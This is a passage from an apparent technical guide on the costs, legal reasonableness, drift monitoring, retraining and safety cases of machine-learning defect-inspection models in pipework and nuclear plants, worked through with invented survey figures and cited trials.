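| 3% | 1,161 | 73% | 2.6 hours |
| 5% | 1,343 | 84% | 5.2 hours |
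| 7% | 1,525 | 95% | 20 hours |
| 7.5% | 1,571 | 98% | 53 hours |
| 8% | 1,616 | 101% | Grows without limit |

Going from 5% to 7% increases the number of cases by 14% and quadruples the wait. A manager who plans staffing from the average workload would probably not expect that.

Delaying a review costs money because severe places stay closed for longer. If the 5% chance of a leak builds up evenly over the year until the next survey, each week of delay costs about £9,600 for a severe place. For an average referral, which has a 7% chance of being severe, it costs about £680, far more than the review itself. The reviewer should take flagged places first, because a week's delay costs about £1,550 for a flagged place and £96 for an out-of-envelope one.

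The formula is too optimistic for most surveys, because crews usually collect readings in a campaign. If the invented crew surveys all 10,000 places in ten weeks, 134 hours of review arrive each week, and one person working 37 hours a week would finish about six months after the crew. It would take four reviewers to keep up. Zander and colleagues suggest choosing the number of inspectors by solving their cost problem for each possible staffing level, from nobody to enough people to check every part. Their calculation accounts for the limit on how many parts people can inspect but not for waiting, so it will recommend too few people where delay is expensive. They also suggest raising the assumed defect rate for a while after finding a defect, since a broken machine can turn out a run of bad parts. Such runs are also a reason to leave some slack in staffing.

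### Comparing the policies

Opening all 10,000 places costs £10 million a year, and the comparison assumes that it misses nothing. Surveying everything from outside costs £1 million.

Suppose first that reviewers read all 1,343 referrals and send 40% of them to be opened. The reviews cost £67,000 and the 537 openings cost £537,000. Adding the survey brings the direct cost to £1.6 million. The reviewers miss 10% of the 95 severe places referred to them, and the model missed another 4.6, so about 14 severe places stay unopened, at an expected cost of £7.1 million. The operator saves £1.3 million compared with opening everything.

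If the crew opens every referred place without desk review, the direct cost rises to £2.3 million, but the only defects left unopened are the 4.6 the model missed. The saving is £5.4 million. Desk review avoids about £740,000 in net costs but adds about £4.8 million in expected leak costs.

| Policy | Direct cost | Severe places left closed | Expected leak cost | Saving against opening everything |
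|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey, open nothing | £0 | 100 | £50.0m | −£40.0m |
| Open all 10,000 | £10.0m | 0 | £0 | None |
| Review all referrals, open 40% | £1.6m | 14.1 | £7.1m | £1.3m |
| Open all referrals | £2.3m | 4.6 | £2.3m | £5.4m |
| Open flagged places, review out-of-envelope ones | £1.6m | 5.4 | £2.7m | £5.7m |
| Open flagged places, review everything else | £2.2m | 1.3 | £0.6m | £7.2m |

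Reviewing all referrals is better than opening them only if reviewers miss fewer than about 1.5% of severe places, because £740,000 is about 1.5% of the £47.7 million at stake in those 95 places. Showing with 95% confidence that their miss rate is this low would take about 200 known severe curves without a miss, which is two years' supply. Even if reviewers never sent on a sound place, the limit would rise only to 2.5%, so greater accuracy on sound pipe would not be enough to justify the policy.

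The last two rows assume that reviewers still miss 10% of severe places but send on only 2% of sound ones. The first of these rows shows a small gain over opening all referrals, because a refused reading has only a 1% chance of being severe and costs less to review than to open. If reviewers sent on 40% of the refused readings too, nearly all of that gain would disappear.

The last row shows a larger gain, but the gain depends on the reviewer finding defects among the 8,657 places that the model rated sound. Reading the curves for those places and opening the sound ones sent on by mistake costs about £606,000. To recover that cost, the reviewer has to find at least 26% of the model's 4.6 misses, which a reviewer who misses the same defects as the model would not do.

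None of the rows includes the cost of proving that the model works. ENIQ (2025) says that industries outside nuclear power have rarely used its qualification method because of its perceived cost and duration, and it advises weighing that cost against the benefit. The Czech research centre at Řež has used the method for five non-destructive inspections and one diagnostic method at fossil-fuelled power stations. For the pipework, 230 corroded specimens at an invented £5,000 each would cost £1.15 million. The saving from opening all referrals covers this in under three months, while the saving from reviewing them takes more than ten. If the operator replaces the model every year and needs new specimens each time, trials use up most of the saving from review.

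### Changing the inputs

The ranking of policies depends on prices and rates that an operator can only estimate. The table varies one input at a time.

| Input | Invented value | Where the choice changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a severe place leaks | 5% | Below 0.8%, reviewing referrals beats opening them. Above 5.9%, opening all 10,000 places beats reviewing referrals |
| Cost of opening a place | £1,000 | Above about £6,000, reviewing referrals beats opening them |
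| Severe places among 10,000 | 100 | Above about 325, opening all places beats opening referrals |

The cost of opening probably matters most in practice, because it varies so much between industries. Burch estimated £8,000 to £20,000 for ten metres of offshore pipe in Norway, which is enough to make a desk review worthwhile even if the reviewer misses 10%. If digging up a buried pipeline cost an invented £100,000, opening a place with a 16% chance of being severe would cost more than the £80,000 expected loss from leaving it closed. A pipeline operator with those figures needs a person or a better measurement to check the model's flags before digging, while the pipework operator would do better to send the crew straight to the flagged places.

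The two kinds of model error also differ in cost. In the invented survey, when the crew opens every referral, each additional percentage point of detection saves about £460,000 a year, and each additional percentage point of false calls costs about £91,000. A model that found 99% of severe places and wrongly flagged 20% of sound ones would therefore be about £470,000 a year cheaper than the present one, although it would double the number of referrals. The operator would need enough crews to open them all to achieve that saving.

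Elen, Prowant and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis*, tested a commercial system called Box for the US nuclear regulator. They ran it on ultrasonic scans of test pieces with known flaws in welds between different metals. It found 92.5% of the flaws, with a 95% range of 81% to 99%, and its false call probability was 44%. A newer version found every flaw but made more false calls. Elen also reports this result in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*. Whether the newer version is an improvement depends on what false calls and missed flaws cost the plant. The test probably also understates the reviewers' work. The software often marked the same flaw several times, and the graders discarded the duplicates before scoring, but a reviewer would have to look at them. Test pieces also contain far more flaws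 than plant welds, so a smaller share of the alarms would be real in service.

### Measured review time

The best field measurements come from inspections of nuclear reactor lids. Dozens of metal tubes pass through each lid, and during a shutdown analysts read miles of ultrasonic data to look for cracks in them. In a 2022 technical brief, EPRI describes a trial at an American plant in which software marked suspicious regions and analysts read only those.

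The team first ran the software on data from the plant's previous shutdown. It flagged about 5% of the data, and the analysts finished in four hours. One of them estimated that reading everything would have taken nearly three days. Many flags came from a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes, so the team retrained the model on three of the plant's files, and the flagged share fell to 2%. On the new data from 78 tubes, the software again flagged about 2%, which cut 4.4 miles of data to 463 feet. The analysts took about four minutes per tube, or a little over five hours, and reached the same results as the qualified contractor who read everything.

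The five hours were measured, but the saving is partly an estimate because nobody timed the same people reading the same data without the software. The trial ran alongside the normal inspection, so it did not shorten that year's work. The baseline also varies between accounts. EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025) cites an estimate of 90 minutes per tube, which would make 117 hours for 78 tubes. A value guide from EPRI (2025) describes one trial in which a four-day review took about four hours, and a utility whose review time fell from several days to under three hours. All of these suggest a reduction of at least 90%. However, EPRI developed the software, so independent timing would be better evidence.

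How much a person has to read also depended heavily on the material.

| Data | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| New reactor lid before service, 65 tubes | Under 1% |
| Field trial, after retraining | About 2% |
| Same plant's earlier data, before retraining | About 5% |
| Plant where inspectors had missed or misread cracks in several successive inspections | 13% |
| Test pieces of the kind used for qualification | 13% to 59% |

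EPRI attributes the fourth row to an inspection set-up that was rare in the training data, and the last row to the large number of flaws in the pieces. A utility that budgets for 2% and then changes its scanning equipment could face several times the work it planned for. EPRI suggests estimating the workload beforehand by running the software on the last shutdown's data, which costs little and needs no qualification.

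Only about 13% of the flags in the field trial were errors with no identifiable cause. More than half came from weld boundaries or mechanical marks. These are usually harmless, but EPRI thinks a person should examine them. So the retraining removed flags that had a physical cause. The team checked that detection on its benchmark data had not fallen. This check was necessary because a model taught to ignore the end of a tube could also ignore a crack there.

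Vattenfall, which owns the Ringhals plant in Sweden, put the software into service in 2025 as the first reader of all the data. According to EPRI Journal, it was the first AI application at a nuclear plant that needed regulatory approval. The analysts did not trust it and read 100% of the data themselves, so it initially saved them no work. They stopped this full review after several days, and at the second shutdown the plant relied on the software from the start. EPRI Journal reports that the examination took less time but does not give the hours saved. A few days of agreement on mostly sound tubes is weak evidence about missed flaws. The earlier blind test, in which the software flagged every known flaw, is better evidence.

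Published figures are sparser outside nuclear power. Virkkunen (2025) describes ultrasonic inspection of hollow axles by the testing company DEKRA, where inspectors have looked only at the places marked by software since 2019, but gives no count of hours or misses. SewerAI, a software vendor, reports that a search of sewer videos for cross-bores, which are gas or other utility lines accidentally drilled through a sewer, took 32 hours instead of 108. The software initially found 39 of the 40 cross-bores. Reviewers had 19 hours of footage to watch and spent another 13 hours loading videos and rewatching blurred sections. An operator who estimated review time from the amount of flagged footage alone would have needed about two thirds more time than planned.

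Remote inspection can even add review work, which offsets part of the labor saved by not putting up scaffolding. EPRI noted around 2020 that drones make it easier to inspect the concrete buildings around reactors, but that the volume of images they produce adds to analysts' workload and reduces the benefit.

### Forecast savings

The largest savings figures in this field are forecasts, including three from ONR's 2026 project. Using AI to read weld radiographs might save about £20 million on a typical new nuclear power station. Better measurement of radioactive sludge might save £100 million to £500 million at Sellafield, the former reprocessing site in north-west England. Automatic sorting of mixed radioactive waste might save more than £400 million across the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's estate, if the authority develops the technology and uses it widely.

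The organisations that would use the technology produced the two waste estimates, and ONR repeats them. ONR's *Accelerating deployment of artificial intelligence in nuclear installations* (2025), the application for the project's funding, had already cited a conference paper by Sellafield staff and colleagues for savings of several hundred million pounds. The number may look more independent than it is when it appears in a regulator's report.

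The sludge forecast was also made before the system existed. The planned system would film drops of sludge, measure how they deform, and advise an operator how full to make a storage container. When ONR wrote its report, the developers had not yet created the training data. Their preliminary target is to classify two of every three drops correctly. That may be enough, since a qualified person decides how full to make the container, but nobody has measured how much extra waste each container would hold with the system's advice.

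ONR reports that the current sorting software detects about 80% of the items it should, which could reverse the forecast. People now separate the waste by careful inspection and gamma measurement, and no items are sent to the wrong category. In the design ONR describes, a gamma detector checks the items that the software has picked out, which would do little for the 20% it missed. The £400 million saving depends on closing that gap or on people continuing to check the rest, and those checks would use up some of the saving. The radiograph forecast has a similar weakness, because the number of clean films that people must still read depends on the false call rate, which the developers' test did not measure.

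### From shorter reviews to less physical work

Faster review shortens a shutdown only if the review is on the critical path, the chain of jobs that sets the restart date. Suppose the analysts at a reactor finish in four hours instead of four days, but the crew needs those four days to replace a pump before restart. The plant restarts on the same date, and only the analysts' time is saved. EPRI claims outage and radiation-dose savings for its software but gives no numbers. It expects the dose savings to come from finding out earlier whether a repair is needed and planning it better. The analysts read the data away from the reactor, and the probe still has to scan every tube.

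Rules can also require excavations that better analysis would avoid. American pipeline operators send instruments through their pipes and must respond to certain kinds of damage within set times. INGAA, AGA and GPA Midstream (2025), three pipeline trade associations, argue that parts of the current requirements limit the use of advanced analysis of this data, and that changing them would reduce unnecessary excavations. Their members pay for the digging, but the forecast is plausible because an operator cannot cancel an excavation that the rules require, however high the software's confidence. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety Repair Criteria for Hazardous Liquid and Gas Transmission Pipelines* (2026), a proposal from the US pipeline regulator, would revise both the response times and the repair criteria.

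Comparable counts from refineries and wind farms seem to be missing. A refinery could count the vessel entries avoided by using the software, and a wind farm the blade inspections by technicians. Either would apply its old and new rules to the same year's data and count the jobs that only the old rule would have ordered. It could then carry out a random sample of those jobs to estimate how many defects the new rule would have missed. Without the sample, an operator could reduce physical work by raising the model's threshold and not know how many more defects it was missing.

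### Harm that the prices leave out

Crews who open equipment risk falling from scaffolding, breathing bad air inside vessels and receiving radiation doses near reactors. The £1,000 price of opening insulation covers wages and materials but not those risks.

A hypothetical calculation shows how worker deaths and missed defects affect the choice between opening every place and opening only those the model refers. Suppose each opening takes two people eight hours, and one worker dies for every 10 million hours of such work. Opening all 10,000 places takes 160,000 hours and causes an average of 0.016 deaths a year, while opening only the 1,343 referrals causes 0.002. The 4.6 severe places that the model missed cause 0.23 leaks a year. If one leak in ten kills somebody, those leaks add 0.023 deaths, which brings the total for opening only the referrals to 0.025 and makes opening everything safer.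 If fewer than about 6% of leaks are fatal, opening only the referrals is safer, because the avoided work would have killed more people than the leaks.

The calculation adds together risks to people in different positions. The scaffolders have training, equipment and some say in how they do the job, while a passer-by near a leaking pipe has none of these. An operator may reasonably give the two groups different weight, but should do so openly.

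Opening a place can also damage it. *Right Sizing Integrity Digs with Desktop and Field Validation*, from the inspection contractor Acuren, lists accidental strikes on the pipeline or neighbouring utilities, coating damage when soil moves the pipe, and damage to the exposed pipe outside working hours. On insulated pipework, a badly resealed jacket lets in the water that causes corrosion. If one opening in 200 led to a new severe place, opening everything would create 50 a year, half as many as the survey was meant to find. Assuming that opening never misses a defect or causes damage therefore makes opening everything, the most cautious option, look better than it is.

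### Reasonable practicability

British law requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after the unsupported side of a mine roadway fell and killed a miner. Employers must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The nuclear industry calls this standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

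Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, a precaution is not worth taking if it costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose the invented pipes carry a cheap but toxic fluid, so that deaths are the only loss that matters. Each severe place left closed has a 5% chance of leaking, and each leak has a 10% chance of killing somebody. If a death is valued at £2 million, close to the figure in UK government appraisals, the expected harm is £10,000 per place. Opening all referrals instead of reviewing them costs about £740,000 more and leaves 9.5 fewer severe places closed, which prevents £95,000 of expected harm. The cost is nearly eight times the benefit, so the ordinary test favours keeping the desk reviews. However, an operator who kept them would have to persuade a court or regulator that this ratio is grossly disproportionate.

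The law sets no fixed ratio of cost to averted harm, though engineers often use factors of up to about ten for the most serious risks. Opening all 10,000 places instead of only the referrals costs £7.7 million more and averts £46,000 of harm, a ratio of about 170. An operator should have no trouble defending the decision to open only the referrals, especially since the extra openings endanger crews.

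The burden of proof also differs from that of a business case, because under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 an accused employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Regulators look first at what good practice requires, and they are sceptical of an operator who proposes to remove an existing protection because it costs money. An operator who already strips all its insulation and wants to rely on a model is in that position, and needs to show that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The saving of £5.4 million is not enough to show this by itself.

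ONR expects the comparison to cover a system's whole life and to include the alternatives to AI, with the risks and benefits of each. It acknowledges that real-world data for such comparisons are often limited and that AI can fail less predictably than traditional software. It therefore suggests extra protective measures early on, which an operator may relax as evidence accumulates. The Ringhals analysts' complete re-reading is one such measure. In the invented survey, reading every curve that the model clears would cost £433,000 in the first year, and the operator should budget for this before claiming a saving.

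## Monitoring the system and deciding when to re-validate

An operator can safely relax its early precautions only if service records show that the system still works as well as it did in the trials. The model is frozen, but probes wear, lines run at new temperatures and reviewers change. Such changes are called drift when they can invalidate the earlier evidence. The table lists five records that help to reveal drift in the invented survey, assuming that crews open every flagged place and a reviewer reads the curves for the rest.

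| Record | Normal level | When the operator has it | Harmless reason for a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | 13% of readings | Same day | The crew reaches a line with galvanised jackets |
| Input data, such as insulation thickness and signal strength | Last year's averages | Same day | The crew moves to larger pipes |
| Reviewer overrides | 2% of cleared curves sent on | Within days | A new, more cautious reviewer |
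| False-call rate | 5% of sound places | After crews open the flagged places | Inspectors start to count moderate wall loss as severe |
| Findings on opening | 16% of flagged places severe | After crews open the flagged places | Crews go to the oldest lines first |

Confirmation that a call was false arrives late, so the operator also needs the flag rate, the share of readings that the model flags. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026) treats a sudden change in flag rate as worth investigating. It also warns that "normal" drifts as yarn lots, dye batches and patterns change. On the pipework, the amount of real corrosion can change the rate. If the crew spends a week on lines where 5% of places are severe, the week's flags rise from about 54 to 87, although the model works as before.

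### Where the false-call warning fails

ENIQ's advice to watch for a rise in false calls works for some kinds of drift but not others. Suppose the model's scores for sound places follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the scores for severe places follow the same distribution centred 3.3 higher, and the threshold lies halfway between the two centres. This gives the invented model's 95% detection and 5% false calls. The table shows what happens if the scores change.

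| Change in the scores | Possible cause | False-call rate | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5% | 95% |
| All spread 30% more widely | Electrical noise | 10% | 90% |
| All rise by 0.3 | Pipes hotter than the calibration point | 9% | 97% |
| All fall by 0.6 | Pipes cooler than the calibration point | 1.2% | 85% |
| Only the severe places fall, by 0.6 | Thicker insulation, which averages out local wall loss | 5% | 85% |

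The advice works well for the noisy data. Over a year, the noise adds about 480 false calls and only five misses, so the false calls are much easier to notice. But if all the scores rise, the false-call rate triggers the same warning even though detection has improved.

If all the scores fall, false calls drop by three quarters but misses triple. The operator should therefore investigate a fall in false calls as seriously as a rise, even though a maintenance manager would probably welcome it.

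In the last row, the false-call rate doesn't change. The model flags about nine fewer places a year, but the yearly number of flags varies by more than 20 either way through chance alone. Those nine places carry an expected loss of about £4.6 million, and the operator needs another way to notice them.

### A control chart

A control chart plots a rate over time between an upper and a lower limit, and an engineer investigates when a point falls outside them. For a rate p measured on n places, the usual limits are

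p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

The crew in the invented example surveys about 900 sound places a week that pass the envelope checks. With p at 5%, the limits are 2.8% and 7.2%, so the engineer investigates any week with 65 or more false calls, or with 25 or fewer. Chance alone would cause an alarm in roughly one week in 300. The noisy data in the table above, and the data that lower every score, would almost certainly raise an alarm in the first week. If the false-call rate rose only to 7%, the chance of an alarm would be about 40% each week.

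A daily chart of 90 places would have a lower limit below zero, so a fall in false calls could never raise an alarm. A single chart for the whole site can also hide a local problem. If the model wrongly flags a quarter of the 60 sound places on one line, the week's total rises from 45 to 57, which is inside the limits. On a chart for that line alone, the 15 false calls would be far above the limit of eight.

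More charts bring more false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring cycles with batches of various sizes. One of the measures it tested, the population stability index, sorts readings into bins and adds up

(a − e) × ln(a/e)

over the bins, where a is a bin's share of the new readings and e its share of the reference readings. It gave frequent false alarms with fewer than about 200 readings. With ten bins and no change in the data, the index averages about 9/n, which for a batch of 50 is 0.18. Many teams raise an alarm at 0.2. Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests, cut the false alarms substantially but often missed more of the real changes. The paper's concern is that engineers who get too many alerts start to ignore them or switch them off. Five records checked weekly for ten weeks make 50 checks. At a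 5% false alarm rate each, that means two or three false alarms a season, while the wider limits above would give one about every six or seven seasons.

Recalculating the limits every year can hide a slow change. If the false-call rate starts at 5% and falls by 0.4 percentage points a year, no year looks unusual to an engineer who compares it only with the one before. After six years the rate is 2.6%, and if all the scores have been sinking together, detection is down to about 91%. Comparing each year with the original 5% would probably raise an alarm in the second year. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), a review of computer models that follow real equipment through its sensor data, warns that repeated resetting can also cause delays or tie a detector to an outdated reference.

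### Now, the near past and the near future

A weekly chart covers the near past, one of three time scales combined in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023). Present-time monitoring checks each input or output as it arrives, near-past monitoring looks for patterns such as oscillation over a recent window, and near-future monitoring extends a trend to see whether it will cross a limit. Kaakai and Raffi reason that one wrong answer rarely causes an accident in a system with no single point of failure, whereas errors that persist are more likely to coincide with another failure. The invented pipework doesn't fully meet that condition, because a single miss can lead to a leak if nobody reads a cleared curve.

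Kaakai and Raffi applied their approach to a model that classifies photographs of rear-axle welds at a Renault plant. They tested the model on altered images, found that its performance dropped sharply outside a certain range of brightness, and wrote rules that raise an alarm for images that are too dark, too light or too blurred. LNE, a French testing laboratory, evaluated the rules on 11,000 images. The rules detected 90% to 100% of the clearly degraded images, depending on the fault, but between a fifth and a third of the alarms were for images with little or nothing wrong. Kaakai and Raffi give results only for the present-time checks and support the other two time scales by reasoning alone.

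In the pipework inspection, faults that grow steadily are easy to predict in the near term. Suppose the daily reading on the steel reference plate is 1% high after four weeks and 2% high after eight. At that rate it will reach the 5% tolerance in week 20, so the operator can replace the probe between campaigns. If a jacketing contractor switches to galvanised steel overnight, there is no such trend to warn the operator.

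### Opening a sample of cleared places

The direct way to find misses is to open some of the places the model cleared. In the invented survey, the model clears 8,657 places, of which about 4.6 are severe. Opening a random 5% of the cleared places, or 433, would cost £433,000, and the crew would find 0.23 severe places on average. In about four years out of five, it would find none.

If detection fell from 95% to 85%, the cleared places would include about 14 severe ones, and the sample would contain an average of 0.69 of them. The chance of the sample containing none would be 0.95¹⁴, or about half, so a clean sample is almost no evidence that the model still works.

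The crew would need to open a larger sample, about a fifth of the cleared places, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one severe place when detection is 85%. This would cost £1.7 million a year. But a sample of that size would also include at least one severe place in 63% of years when nothing has changed, so the operator couldn't conclude much from a single find either.

The operator can find more misses by sampling where they are likely. In the earlier invented split of scores, three of the five missed places were among the 1,410 cleared places with the highest scores. Opening 433 of those would find about 0.9 severe places on average, four times as many as a random sample. This method can't reveal a fault that gives severe places very low scores, so some of the openings should stay random. Places that crews open for other work provide evidence without extra openings, although they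 come mostly from lines that need maintenance.

For the same £433,000, a reviewer could read every cleared curve. If the reviewer finds 90% of the model's misses, the crew would confirm about four misses a year at 95% detection and about 12 at 85%, a difference the operator would notice. The opened sample's one advantage is that it can also reveal wall loss that the probe averaged away.

If unacceptable defects are as rare as the industry hopes, the sampling of cleared weld radiographs in ONR's project would have the same weakness as the 433 openings, although a film can be reread cheaply.

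### Inserting known defects

The alternative is to insert known defects into the data stream, as with the curves planted to test reviewers. If the operator inserts 100 known severe cases a year and investigates after ten or more misses, a model that still detects 95% would trigger an investigation in about 3% of years. A model that detects only 85% would trigger one in about 94% of years. No random sample of cleared places that the operator can afford would detect that decline nearly as reliably.

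The longest experience with this method comes from airports, where software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million such insertions, shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, to find how many it takes to tell good screeners from weak ones. About 100 per person gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last half-year, the same reliability required 189, because the average detection rate had climbed and the screeners differed less. A reliability of 0.9, which testing experts recommend where a score has consequences for the person, took between 357 and 728 insertions per person.

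The scores also predicted how well screeners caught prohibited items that auditors tried to carry through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching them. They caught 79% of the auditors' items overall, but a larger share of the inserted ones. Inserted images can look artificial, and screeners may come to recognise them. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easy images when average detection approaches 90%. An operator should therefore use planted curves to see whether a reviewer is getting worse, not to estimate the detection rate on real corrosion.

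A frozen model will give last year's curves the same scores as before, so inserting them again tests only whether the software has changed. To reveal drift, an inserted defect signal must include the effects of the probe, instrument and insulation in use today. *System and Method for Nondestructive Testing Simulation*, an invention from Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), presents virtual flaws to an inspector during routine work alongside any real ones. The eddy current testing circuit in SwRI's *Method and System for Injecting Virtual Flaw Signals* takes a reference from the instrument's own excitation signal, changes its strength and phase under computer control, and adds the result to the probe's signal, so the inserted flaw is combined with the noise present during the inspection.

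A test with virtual flaws would reveal an erratic instrument, but it may not reveal the effect of thicker insulation, because a virtual flaw is only as blurred as its designer makes it. For the pipework, a better test is for the crew to scan a few lengths of corroded pipe every week, insulated and jacketed exactly as the contractor now does on site. Ten such specimens are too few for a 90/95 trial, but they work well for monitoring because the engineer can compare each specimen's score with its earlier ones and see it falling before the model first misses the corrosion.

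The operator must keep a register of inserted readings so that crews don't open pipe for a defect that doesn't exist and the inserted curves stay out of the control charts. Occasionally, the operator could also leave a known corroded spot, already due for replacement, in the ordinary survey without telling the crew. Like the auditors' bags, this tests the technician as well as the software.

### What to test again after a change

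The digital twins review points out that an alarm shows that the data may have changed, not that the model is inadequate for its task. An alarm should therefore start an investigation, during which the operator treats the affected group of readings as out-of-envelope and sends them to people. The operator also has to decide how far back to look. If the weekly specimen scan passed in week 3 and failed in week 4, a reviewer has to reread about 870 cleared curves, costing £43,000, whereas a yearly scan would leave the whole campaign in doubt.

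ONR distinguishes intentional changes, such as upgrades and maintenance, from unintentional ones, such as a shift in the data, and says that either can invalidate earlier evidence. *AssuranceOps*, guidance from the Norwegian classification society DNV, recommends reviewing the evidence whenever the system changes, a problem appears or new information arrives, to decide which parts are still usable.

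| Change | What to test again | What still stands |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement probe of the same type | Scores from the old and new probes on the same places | The trials, if the scores agree |
| New type of probe | Detection, false calls and the out-of-envelope detector, unless paired scores agree closely | The limits on pipes and insulation, after a check |
| Software update that leaves the network alone | All archived trial files, whose scores must match the old ones | Everything, if they match |
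| Retrained network | Detection on new blind defects, false calls, thresholds and detector | The list of conditions to test |
| Process change, such as a line that now runs cooler | Whether the line is still inside the envelope, and how common severe loss is | The trials, if it is inside |
| New site | Scores against bare steel at places due for stripping | The trials, for conditions that the comparison supports |

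Paired tests can take much less work than another trial. Suppose the crew measures 60 places, half of them corroded, with both probes, and the new probe's scores are 0.3 lower on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the differences. The standard error is then about 0.06, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance, and on the bell curves above it would reduce detection from 95% to about 91%. A hit-or-miss trial on 30 defects would be unlikely to show this reduction, because the old probe would miss about 1.5 defects on average and the new one about 2.7.

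A process change can make the system unsafe without affecting the model. If more lines start running at temperatures where water collects under the jacket and the number of severe places triples, the model still finds 95% of them, but it now misses about 14 a year instead of 4.6. The detection trials remain valid, but the threshold and review policy need revisiting.

### Retraining beside a frozen model

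The operator will eventually want a model that has learned from the new data. ENIQ's only suggestion on continuous learning is that a second copy (M2) could learn beside the frozen model (M1) and replace it once qualified. Until M2 is qualified, the operator can compare the two models' results at places crews have opened.

Crews mostly open places that M1 flagged, so that comparison can show whether M2 makes fewer false calls but gives little information about M1's misses. The same gap affects M2's training. If the developers label every unopened place as sound, only about 0.05% of those labels are wrong. But the wrong labels cover one in twenty of the severe places, and these are the places M2 most needs to learn from. Training on those labels would teach M2 to repeat M1's mistakes. Places found by reviewers, random openings and leaks are therefore far more useful as training data than thousands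 of cleared curves.

In *Trimming the Risk*, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when inspection models train on their own labels. They studied two systems, one that checks the printing on wooden popsicle sticks and one that looks for faults in glass bottles. Each had an F1 score of about 93% on its development images. They then collected 356 stick images and 455 bottle images from periods when the systems did badly in production, and retrained each model in two ways. One used all the new images with the model's own labels. The other first removed images the model had low confidence on, then images that looked too different from the original data.

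| System and model | F1 on original validation images | F1 on production images |
|---|---|---|
| Sticks, original | 93.2% | 45.8% |
| Sticks, retrained on all own labels | 91.7% | 48.8% |
| Sticks, retrained on filtered labels | 88.0% | 59.7% |
| Bottles, original | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| Bottles, retrained on all own labels | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| Bottles, retrained on filtered labels | 93.8% | 79.1% |

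The unfiltered bottle model got worse on both the old and the new images. Filtering by low confidence alone worked poorly there because it let through 30.5% of the production images with wrong labels. Most of the improvement came from removing unfamiliar images.

Filtering prevented the damage to the bottle model, but the results don't support automatic retraining. After both filters, about 15% of the remaining labels were wrong. The developers had required 90% on the validation images before trying a model in production, and the filtered stick model no longer met that threshold. The production scores also include images used in the retraining, so they probably overstate the gain.

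The causes of these problems matter more than the percentages. The stick printer had a damaged ink dispenser that smudged the prints, and the better response was to repair it. The bottle line had poor camera exposure and a new kind of defect, an open mark on the bottle's body, on which the model did little better than chance. Abbassi and colleagues conclude that even repeated cycles of their method would not teach a model to detect defects unlike those it has already learned. Someone has to recognise and label such defects.

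In one factory, the model is retrained at fixed intervals, during production pauses, because a trigger based on performance would need true labels that the factory doesn't have. The hypothetical operator has a pause between yearly campaigns, but a revision that raised detection from 95% to 97% would take about 15 months to recover the £1.15 million cost of its trial.

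## Building the safety case and having it judged

An operator with a tested model and a monitoring plan still has to persuade someone else to accept them, such as an internal safety committee, a qualification body or a regulator. The usual document for this is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

Between September 2025 and March 2026, ONR used a regulatory sandbox to explore what such a case might look like for machine learning. In a regulatory sandbox, regulators and companies work through a proposed use together before anyone asks for permission. Nuclear companies brought their own plans for reading weld films and handling radioactive waste. In a series of workshops, the group drafted fragments of mock safety cases and asked what evidence each would need.

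### Claims, arguments and evidence

The mock cases followed a format that nuclear operators already use. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model finds at least 90% of severe patches through 90 mm of insulation". Evidence is a record, such as the results of a blind trial. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it might be that 45 hits out of 46 demonstrate the required POD with 95% confidence, and that the 46 specimens were as hard to detect as anything on the site. If the specimens were too easy, the claim could be false even if the trial record had no errors.

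ONR organised the mock cases around three claims. The table sorts the invented survey's material under them.

| Claim | Evidence | What the argument has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are sufficiently defined | The operating envelope, with a check for each limit; the required POD and false-call rate; the rules on who reads what | The list omits nothing that strongly affects the signal, and the required POD is high enough for the risk of a leak |
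| The system meets them initially | Blind trial on 230 corroded specimens; trial on sound places; 145 out-of-envelope readings; reviewers' results on known severe curves | The specimens cover the hardest real conditions, and reviewers do as well at work as in the trial |
| The system will meet them in future | Weekly scans of corroded pipe, planted curves, control charts, rules for testing after a change | Any drift that matters would show in at least one record soon enough to act on |

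Operators are likely to neglect the claim about requirements because 90/95 looks like a requirement someone else has already set. Suppose the invented operator will accept no more than one leak in ten years. Each severe place left closed has a 5% chance of leaking in a year, so the survey can leave at most two closed. The readings inside the envelope include 92 severe places, and a model with a POD of exactly 90% misses 9.2 of them on average. If nobody reads the curves that the model clears, the operator should expect a leak about every two years.

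Having a reviewer read the cleared curves reduces that risk, but the claim then depends on the reviewer. The reviewer also handles the eight severe places outside the envelope and misses an average of 0.8 places there, so the claim allows only 1.2 of the model's misses to go uncaught. The reviewer therefore has to find 87% of the places the model missed. If the model's true POD is 95%, finding 74% is enough, but a trial that just meets 90/95 demonstrates only 90%. There is even less evidence about reviewers, because the model misses only about five places a year, too few to establish how often a reviewer finds them. The operator can't support the claim until it has collected more examples of what the model misses.

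### Weld films, mixed waste and sludge

ONR limited the project to narrow models, each trained on labelled examples for a single task and then frozen.

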